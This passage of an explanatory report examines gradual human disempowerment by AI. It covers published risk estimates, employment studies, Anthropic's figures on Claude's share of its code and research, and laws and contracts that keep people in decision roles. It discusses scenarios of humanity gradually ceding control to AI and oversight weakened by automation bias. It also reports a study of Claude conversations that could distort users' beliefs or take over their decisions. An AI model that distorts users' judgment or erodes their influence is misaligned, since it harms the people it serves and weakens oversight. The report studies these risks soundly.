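He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen whoever is in power. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt interrupted them.

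Jedlička acknowledges that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, but he thinks they could grow if people had other grievances as well, such as surveillance or censorship. He also thinks that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it.

Resistance also has to affect the organizations that are replacing people. If a town kept out a data center, for example, a local insurer could still fill its vacancies with AI agents running on computers in another state. The decision would affect the insurer only if computing became more expensive as a result, and a small price increase would slow replacement without stopping it.

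National laws could do more, because they can apply to every competitor in a country. But Jedlička expects countries to take different paths, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that hold back could still lose ground to the others.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

Critch gave one of the highest estimates in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as seeing a 50% chance that humanity would gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. He reasoned that pollution, the loss of resources or war could kill everyone once AI had automated enough industries to support an economy without people.

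In the interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which can happen without everyone dying, so he and Critch were estimating different things. Davidson's "ten times less likely" is a comparison with other risks, not a probability. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain.

All of these numbers are personal judgments. Nobody has calculated them from past cases, because no society has been through anything similar, and nobody has tested a model that could produce them.

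Moderate disagreement about each step of the argument can produce a large disagreement about its conclusion. Suppose disempowerment requires all five steps in the insurer's table to happen across society. Someone who gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 77% for all five. Someone who gives each step 60% gets 8%. Neither Duvenaud nor Davidson reached his view by this kind of calculation. The first three steps are the easiest to study, since they concern what happens inside organizations that already use AI.

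## What has changed inside organizations that adopted AI, 2022–2026

ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot that large numbers of people used at work, came out in November 2022. Researchers have since used payrolls, job advertisements, surveys and chat logs to study what it and its successors changed. They know most about headcount. Employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can help with, but have mostly kept their experienced staff. Tasks have changed much more than headcount. Influence matters most for disempowerment, but researchers have hardly begun to measure it inside organizations.

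### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The largest study of headcount, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), covers millions of American workers whose employers use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work a language model could help with. The August 2026 revision uses data up to June.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, reports that since November 2022 young people's employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment is therefore at about 89%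 of its starting level in the first group and 110% in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Young people's employment fell largely through attrition, as employers mostly hired fewer of them instead of dismissing more. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as a helper.

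AI may not be the main cause of the decline in entry-level hiring. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his coauthors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly. They think rising interest rates are a more likely cause, along with cuts at big technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

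Brynjolfsson and colleagues can answer some of these objections. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept growing well after interest rates peaked. Young workers in exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

But the economists point out weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on how they set up the calculation. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The decline began before ChatGPT, so other causes probably started it, but those causes don't explain well why it was still growing in 2026.

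### Did employers that adopted AI cut the jobs?

The ADP study compares occupations. Two other studies tried instead to compare employers that use AI with employers that don't, and their results conflict.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) uses American résumés and job advertisements to compare employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at other firms. A firm counted as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

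Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Working with the national statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software developers, office clerks and journalists. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared changes after ChatGPT's release at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with changes at similar workplaces that did not.

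The results rule out effects larger than 2% on total hours and larger than a third of a percentage point on the share of early-career workers. People already employed at these workplaces when chatbots arrived did not lose hours. Even those who used chatbots every day earned no more than they otherwise would have.

Early-career employment fell in several of these Danish occupations. Early-career workers' share started at about 8% and had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Even if each had cut its early-career share by the full third of a point, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual drop.

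The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, when people mostly used AI by asking chatbots questions, while the American payroll gap was still growing in June 2026.

The Danish comparison group also used AI. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard were therefore comparing more AI use with less, which makes any effect harder to see. A firm that hires somebody to build AI into its work has probably gone further than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. But Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good guide to which firms use AI, since a firm can start using a chatbot without hiring a specialist.

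Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. A company that leaves a junior post empty in 2024 because it expects AI to do the work by 2026 would count as a non-adopter in both studies. Its decision would make hiring at non-adopters look more like hiring at adopters and hide part of AI's effect.

The Danish study is strong evidence that encouraging people to use chatbots did not by itself shrink workplaces in the first two years. It can't show what AI agents have done since.

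### The jobs that a layoff count leaves out

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). The true number could be higher or lower, because a company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention it.

The count also leaves out people a company never hired. The insurer in the first example lost all 40 of its human claims handlers without laying anyone off, so it would add nothing to Goldman's total.

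The jobs employers leave unfilled are often those in which people learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and from mentors. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

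Experienced workers start out as beginners. Suppose ten senior people retire from a firm each year, and half of its recruits stay long enough to replace them. The firm needs to hire 20 juniors a year. If it hires 16, it saves money immediately, but about a decade later it gets eight new senior people a year instead of ten.

By then AI may be able to do the senior work too, and the firm might not notice the shortage of senior staff. But it would still have fewer people who could check that work, or take it over again if something went wrong.

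### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. It also reported that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

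Neither figure shows that people write less code than before. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, that code would now be one forty-fifth of the total, or about 2%. Claude would write the other 98% or so without having replaced any of the engineer's writing.

Research has sped up much less than code output, which rose 45-fold. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One possible reason is that researchers do much more than write code. If coding took half their time and became 45 times faster, while everything else took as long as before, they would work 1.96 times as fast overall, or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/45).

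Anthropic's other main figure comes closer to measuring who does the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, one of several measures the company plans to publish regularly. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction, though people still supervise. About 90% of the work meets the lower standard of "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction.

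Anthropic produced the 26% estimate by having its own models rate the work, according to its September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development. The result therefore depends on how the models distinguish leading from helping. If they made that distinction consistently, the increase in the share of work Claude led, from almost none in February to about a quarter in August, is more informative than the 26% figure itself.

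Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line, according to Infobae's October 2026 article on the filing. Huamani adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. People could hardly read everything so many agents produce. If a colleague needed an hour to review an engineer's daily code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same speed would take 45 hours.

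Some engineers may have gained influence, because one person can now try an idea that used to need a team. They may also have lost influence, if AI agents make choices in the code that nobody looks at. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both possibilities.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Most established companies had changed much less. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed people at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, mainly in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that these companies mostly kept a person responsible for the result and that AI did not lead to significant layoffs. But employees spent less time doing tasks and more time supervising AI that did them.

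At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, AI drafted replies to patients' messages, and doctors and nurses edited them. In some companies, customer service staff went from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot's conversations.

In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools said they had taken on new tasks because of them. Roughly a third of all new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's work or making sure people used it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their students' use of it.

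Supervising can be a good job, as it is for airline pilots, or a dull one with little say. Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues warned in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

Experts could lose influence even if their jobs stay the same. At the investment firm MFS, the staff who wrote proposals for new clients had to ask experts around the company for information. MFS wanted an AI tool to predict what the experts would say, using text the firm had already approved. The staff would then edit the tool's draft.

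This would save the experts time. But suppose one of them has begun to doubt an investment strategy since she last wrote about it. She could have told a colleague who came to ask her about it, but colleagues who have the tool might not come. Armstrong and Shah don't discuss this as a loss of influence, but they do worry about teamwork. One financial organization told them that its teams seemed to collaborate less as they used more AI.

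Companies can also set up AI so that people keep making decisions. One technology company used a language model only to summarize and sort customers' questions. Because the company couldn't predict exactly what the model would write, it used a simpler program to send the same reply to everyone with the same kind of question. Whoever approves those replies still decides what customers are told.

The MIT interviews have some of the same limits as the Danish survey. They ended when AI agents were only just arriving. The researchers often spoke to managers rather than to the people whose jobs had changed, and a manager may not notice that an expert has stopped raising objections. The companies were also mostly large and old. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that the bigger change could come from new competitors that organize their work completely differently (between-collective replacement).

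They also think fields such as medicine may eventually need more experts to test the additional ideas AI will produce. If so, the missing juniors would be a problem for employers as well as for the young people.

### Handing over judgments

A person who asks AI to draft a letter can still decide what the letter should say. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people left that decision to the AI too. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

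Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They used a small AI model to remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how likely each remaining conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It also flagged signs that such distortion had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

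| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | User trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01–0.076% | none found |
| Actions | User hands over many personal decisions | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Its figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking the AI's advice may never go back and say so.

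The ratings are approximate. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" from the model would count as agreeing with a "severe" from a person. The small model also wrongly removed at least a tenth of the conversations that people had rated moderate or severe.

Technical work seems to carry less of this risk than private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. But users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to please users might make the problem worse.

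How common delegation appears to be depends heavily on how it is defined. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on another study, of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, in which more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. A task can be consequential even if the person has already decided what the result should be.

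Sharma and colleagues studied individuals rather than organizations, but one of their examples shows how individuals' use of AI can affect an organization. In it, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment doesn't reflect what the person thinks. If many residents did the same, the local council could receive hundreds of comments and still not learn what the residents wanted. The residents would keep their formal right to comment but lose influence.

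The four researchers also expect people to compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI agents alone. Such teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects what their human members value. People could then lose influence over important work while still holding their jobs.

The Danish records allow a rough early test of the competition part of this claim. If workplaces that encouraged chatbots had been taking business from the others by the end of 2024, their total hours might have grown faster, but the records show no faster growth. The test is weak because a team that works more efficiently could win customers without working more hours.

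### A volunteer site that closed

Payroll studies don't cover groups that have no employees. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, announced that it was closing. Its organizers said AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reported that month.

Volunteer teams used to need years to rebuild a game. AI agents are well suited to the task because a computer can check the result against the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026).

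Unlike the insurer's claims department, which carried on without its people, the volunteer group lost its reason to work together. The work carried on without the group, since hobbyists can still rebuild games with AI. An employer can pay its staff to supervise agents, but someone who enjoys solving a puzzle with friends may not want to watch a machine solve it.

The organizers still controlled decomp.dev, since they made the decision to close it. This is only one case, and AI may disrupt other volunteer projects less if computers can't check their work.

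### Who gets their way when staff and AI disagree?

None of these studies measured what happens when an organization's staff want one thing and its AI proposes another. Anthropic has tested a related question, whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test did not show whose choice the project would have followed.

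An organization could count how often its staff overrule the AI, but this number can be misleading. The table shows two invented claims departments.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Handler would have decided differently from the AI | 100 | 20 |
| Handler overrules the AI | 20 | 20 |
| Share of all claims in which the handler overrules the AI | 2% | 2% |
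| Share of disagreements in which the handler prevails | 20% | 100% |

To tell these departments apart, researchers would need to know what the handlers thought before they saw the AI's proposal. They could ask handlers to decide a small random sample of claims before seeing the proposal, then let the process continue as normal. The final payment would show whether the handler's decision or the AI's proposal had prevailed. Handlers might defend a decision more stubbornly after writing it down, so the researchers should also check whether the sampled claims ended differently from the others.

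This would still not fully measure influence, which depends on what happens when people want something different. Suppose the insurer is considering more generous payments to flood victims. Researchers could take the handlers from a randomly chosen half of its teams to visit flooded houses, without changing the AI's instructions. All the handlers would then value the same practice claims without AI.

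If the visits made handlers value the practice claims $1,000 higher on average but raised real payments by only $50, the handlers would have very little influence. If real payments rose by $800 instead, the handlers would have kept most of their influence.

The researchers should follow the teams for at least a year and let the handlers ask for changes to the AI's instructions. A few handlers who got the instructions changed could affect more payments than a whole department overruling the AI one claim at a time. If the insurer introduced AI one team at a time, in random order, the researchers could also compare teams with and without it to see whether AI had reduced the handlers' influence or they had never had much.

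## Contracts and laws that keep people in the role, 2023–2026

If an insurer finds that its claims handlers have lost their influence, it usually has no obligation to act. But in some industries and countries, contracts or laws limit employers' ability to replace people. Like the job guarantees of 1960 and 1974, these rules can protect individual employees, the positions they hold, or people's role in decisions. The rules that best protect people's pay often do little to preserve their influence.

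### Compensation for people who lose their jobs

Chinese tribunals have ruled on whether a company can dismiss a worker it has replaced with AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. Chinese law allows a dismissal if a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators disagreed, because the company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risk of that choice on to its employee.

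A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case it publicized in 2026. An employer had dismissed a man who checked the output of AI models after he refused another post that paid 40% less.

An employer that loses such a case normally owes about two months' pay for each year worked, twice the usual severance, though the employee can ask for the job back instead. Published cases guide other Chinese tribunals but don't bind them. Because these cases concern dismissals, they protect individual employees rather than the role. If Liu's employer had waited for him to retire and then given his work to AI, it would not have owed this compensation.

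### One operator for each crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that protects jobs as well as pay. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, 20,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024. They won a large raise but went back to work with the dispute over automation unresolved. The union and USMX, an alliance of port employers and shipping lines, signed the resulting *Master Contract* in March 2025. It covers container ports from Maine to Texas until 30 September 2030.

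The contract bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the cranes that lift containers on and off ships. Employers may install new remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, but an ILA member must control each crane's horizontal and vertical movements. When a terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator per new crane. A terminal that breaks these rules by introducing technology owes $10,000 a day.

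The rule about operators matters because remote control lets one person run several cranes. Labor Notes reports that workers at a New Jersey terminal lift and place containers by video, and that their employer can assign them more than one crane at a time. Virginia's port planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The new cranes would need 36 operators at busy times, while the port could keep its existing staffing for the old ones.

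The union has no veto over most other technology. An employer must announce its plans and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues, and an arbitrator decides those it can't settle. The union can delay a machine for about seven months and bargain over who will run it, but the arbitrator may rule against the union.

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast gave up this kind of control in 1960. Their current terms, quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, bar the union from interfering with labour-saving devices and recognize that robotic terminals displace workers. When Labor Notes wrote about the East Coast deal, the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports were on the West Coast.

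The ILA's rules preserve jobs for future dockworkers, but starting pay will fall from 60% of the top rate in the contract's first year ($27 against $45 an hour) to 48% in its last ($30 against $63). Recruits can reach the top rate after four qualifying years. The contract also keeps two old royalties, each $1 a ton, on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack. These top up existing workers' wages, whether or not a machine has taken over part of their job.

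### Writers, actors and their digital replicas

Hollywood's writers won their first rules on AI after a strike in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Writers Guild of America's guide to these rules, explains that AI cannot count as a writer. A studio can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them whether material it gives them came from AI. If it gives someone an AI-generated screenplay to rework, it must treat that person as the first writer instead of paying only a rewrite fee.

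This removes one reason to have AI write the first draft, but it protects the writer's pay and credit more than her influence over the story. *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that studios can still give writers AI-written material and instruct them to work from it. A writer might then earn her full fee for a script whose plot she would not have chosen.

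The guild and the studios renewed these terms in 2026, until May 2030. The new agreement, which WGA (2026) published in full, requires a studio to notify the guild if it sells a licence to train a commercial AI system on members' scripts. The guild can ask to meet about the licence and any payment, but it can't refuse the licence. Another clause protects jobs by requiring many streaming and pay-television series to employ two writers during filming, besides the head writer. Each must normally work for at least 20 weeks, or for the whole production if that is shorter.

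The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also faced technology that can copy a particular person. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) distinguishes a *digital replica*, which imitates a real performer, from a *synthetic*, an AI-generated character that looks human but isn't recognizable as a specific person. The union's members ratified the agreement with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported, and it runs until June 2030.

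Producers agreed that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". This is weaker than a ban, but the union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned. A digital replica may count as human performance, so a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds something a replica could not. This is a harder test than comparison with an actor alone, but it also means the rule accepts a computer-generated copy in place of a person on set.

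A producer who uses an actor's existing digital replica must now pay the actor at least the rate for a day's acting. The actor keeps an income without doing the work, and can usually refuse the use. This protects individuals, mainly those famous enough that others want to copy them.

The strike clause does more to protect actors' collective influence. Producers can't use a replica during a strike if its use requires the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work. New York's printers had no such protection in 1974, when the Daily News showed that it could publish without them.

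### Roles the law reserves for people

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware corporation could not give an AI system a vote on its board, which Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has done.

A board needs only one member, though, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports and expert advice. No rule stops a director from accepting an AI system's recommendation every time. If nine human directors all followed the same AI adviser, they would vote as a block, like the AI members in the committee of nine. Section 141(b) keeps formal authority with people and gives shareholders a person to remove or sue, but it can't guarantee that those people influence the board's decisions.

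Licensing laws reserve some decisions for people with particular training. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a doctor or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Health insurers there can use AI to sort requests but not to refuse them. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but therapists there may still use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve themselves. These laws keep decisions with the professional only if the professional has time to form an opinion.

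### The right to overrule a machine

The European Union's AI Act addresses this more directly, though not yet in practice. The current text of its human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 adds that an organization using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

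The strictest part concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match could do a lot of harm.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment published nine days before that date postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and credit. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

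Even then, the article would not cover the invented insurer's flood claims. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of home insurance claims.

German employees can already elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021 the employer must also tell the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

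A lot of AI software records what its users do, so this right can reach far beyond surveillance. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data. Under German law, a works council also can't veto a reorganization that replaces people, but if the change would seriously harm the staff of a company with more than 20 employees, the council can usually insist on a *social plan*, which typically pays compensation.

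A community can also write its own rules. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers without understanding them, according to its program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may use AI, but one author of each paper must explain it on video. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. By November 2026 the public list had 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

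The video is meant to show that a person understands the result, even if AI did the work of discovering it. It is a better test of this than a signature, although an author could rehearse a script written by AI. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but with 1,665 submissions, asking them would take a great deal of the reviewers' time.

### Does the required person decide?

A person who can overrule AI may rarely do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Someone may follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both beginners and experts have this bias, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

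Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the law puts too much of the responsibility on developers. The bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system, such as how many cases they must approve in an hour, which the developer usually doesn't control.

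In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without AI recommendations. People chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other group.

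The doctors still resisted much of the bad advice. If the errors affected only the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points, whereas doctors who copied every error would have got almost nothing right on them. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, by contrast, gave AI too little weight. The effect of requiring human approval is therefore unpredictable and depends on who the people are, what they know and how much time they have.

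Some reviewers have almost no time for each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had flagged the claims by comparing diagnoses with a list of accepted tests, and the doctors signed off on its results in batches. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to pay doctors faster for routine tests. If the figures are right, doctors formally made each decision without enough time to consider the patient.

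In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its results. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that its kind of oversight works in tests. The public could then accept or reject the plan.

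The person who approves the results may also take the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this role a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person, even with little control, can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that nearly always drove without help, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control.

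Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if the lender signs the refusal. To apply this reasoning, a court needs evidence of how much the person relied on the machine, and few organizations collect it.

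### Ways around the rules

Even a well-written safeguard covers only some employers, places or uses.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects | Period | A lawful way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dismissal rulings | Persons | In force | Give work to AI as people leave |
| East and Gulf Coast dock contract | Posts | Until September 2030 | Ship through ports it doesn't cover |
| Writers' agreement | Persons, some posts | Until May 2030 | Buy from companies that haven't signed; film abroad |
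| Actors' agreement | Persons, some posts | Until June 2030 | Use replicas, with consent where required |
| Delaware's rule on directors | Posts | In force | Have one director who follows AI's advice |
| EU human oversight article | Decisions | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Use AI for purposes not on the high-risk list |
| German works councils | Decisions, persons | In force | Operate with too few employees to elect one |
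| STOC's conditions | Understanding | 2027 edition | Publish elsewhere |

Many of these rules apply only if employees invoke them, so they are hardest to apply to firms that start without staff. An insurer with four employees and several hundred AI agents is too small to have a German works council. Even if it grew, German law would generally exempt it from compulsory social plans for its first four years. The exemption helps new businesses survive and also gives them an advantage over older ones that have people to compensate.

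Companies can legally avoid some rules by moving work elsewhere. The requirement to keep two writers on during filming applies only if the whole production takes place in the United States or Canada. A studio could avoid paying those salaries by moving part of the filming to Hungary, although the savings alone would rarely justify the move. Ports can't move, but shippers can send some cargo for the American Midwest through Canada.

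Workers can also give up legal protections in a contract. In the 2026 agreement, the WGA waived a new California law that requires employers to give workers a yearly notice of their rights. The studios promised their best efforts to give writers the state's notice when they start work. The waiver was unrelated to AI and probably did writers little harm, but a union under pressure could give up a more important right in the same way.

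Nominal signatories are a different problem because the organization appears to comply. Delaware's single director, Cigna's doctors and a writer who reworks an AI's plot all fill a role that a rule requires, so an inspector who counted only people or signatures would find nothing wrong.

### What protection costs other people

Customers and competitors pay for some of these safeguards, though they took no part in the negotiations. According to Fortune (2025), port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. If they are right, importers pay for the delay and pass some of the cost on to shoppers, most of whom earn much less than an experienced dockworker.

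The employers' evidence is more mixed. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After it installed modern yard cranes, both volume and hours worked nearly doubled. This is a good argument for allowing the cranes, but it also suggests that they saved space rather than labour, so requiring an operator for each one might have cost the terminal little.

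Licensing has cost customers money for much longer. The 2015 White House report *Occupational Licensing* found that more than a quarter of American workers needed a licence. It cited estimates that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, and noted that most studies found no improvement in quality. These figures predate AI therapy and automated insurance decisions, where the dangers may be greater. Still, while the Illinois ban protects some people from bad advice, it also denies others who can't afford a therapist a program they might have found useful.

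Contracts and laws that protect jobs can disadvantage new workers and new companies. A new dockworker starts at about half the top pay rate, and a new company may be unable to offer a cheaper service because the law requires staff it doesn't need. Established employers sometimes welcome such a law because it limits competition from new companies.

### When to let a safeguard lapse

Some protections should probably end. The strongest candidates are those for jobs whose holders neither improve the result nor have any say over it, like railroad firemen on freight trains if the 1962 commission was right. An employer can keep its promises to current workers and still stop hiring for such a job, but it should first check whether people learn something there that they will need in a more senior one.

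Compulsory approval can also take attention away from the decisions that need it most. Suppose a law requires one of the insurer's handlers to approve 300 AI decisions in a seven-hour day, which gives her 84 seconds for each. If the law let AI settle the 270 most routine claims alone, she would have 14 minutes for each of the other 30, enough to read the file and perhaps phone the customer. She would approve 90% fewer claims, but her influence might well increase.

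This works only if neither the AI nor the manager who wants fewer disputes decides which claims are routine. Otherwise, the flood claims on which handlers disagree with company policy could end up among the 270. The insurer could let the handlers choose the categories and pull any claim back for review. It could also set aside a few routine claims for trainees to decide without AI, so somebody would still know how to do the work if the insurer wanted to reverse the change.

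The dock and Hollywood contracts all expire in 2030, which is an advantage because both sides will know more by then about which posts still matter. However, dockworkers and actors will bargain well only if they can still stop the work. Delaware's rule has no expiry date, but a company can satisfy it with a single director, so repealing it would save very little.
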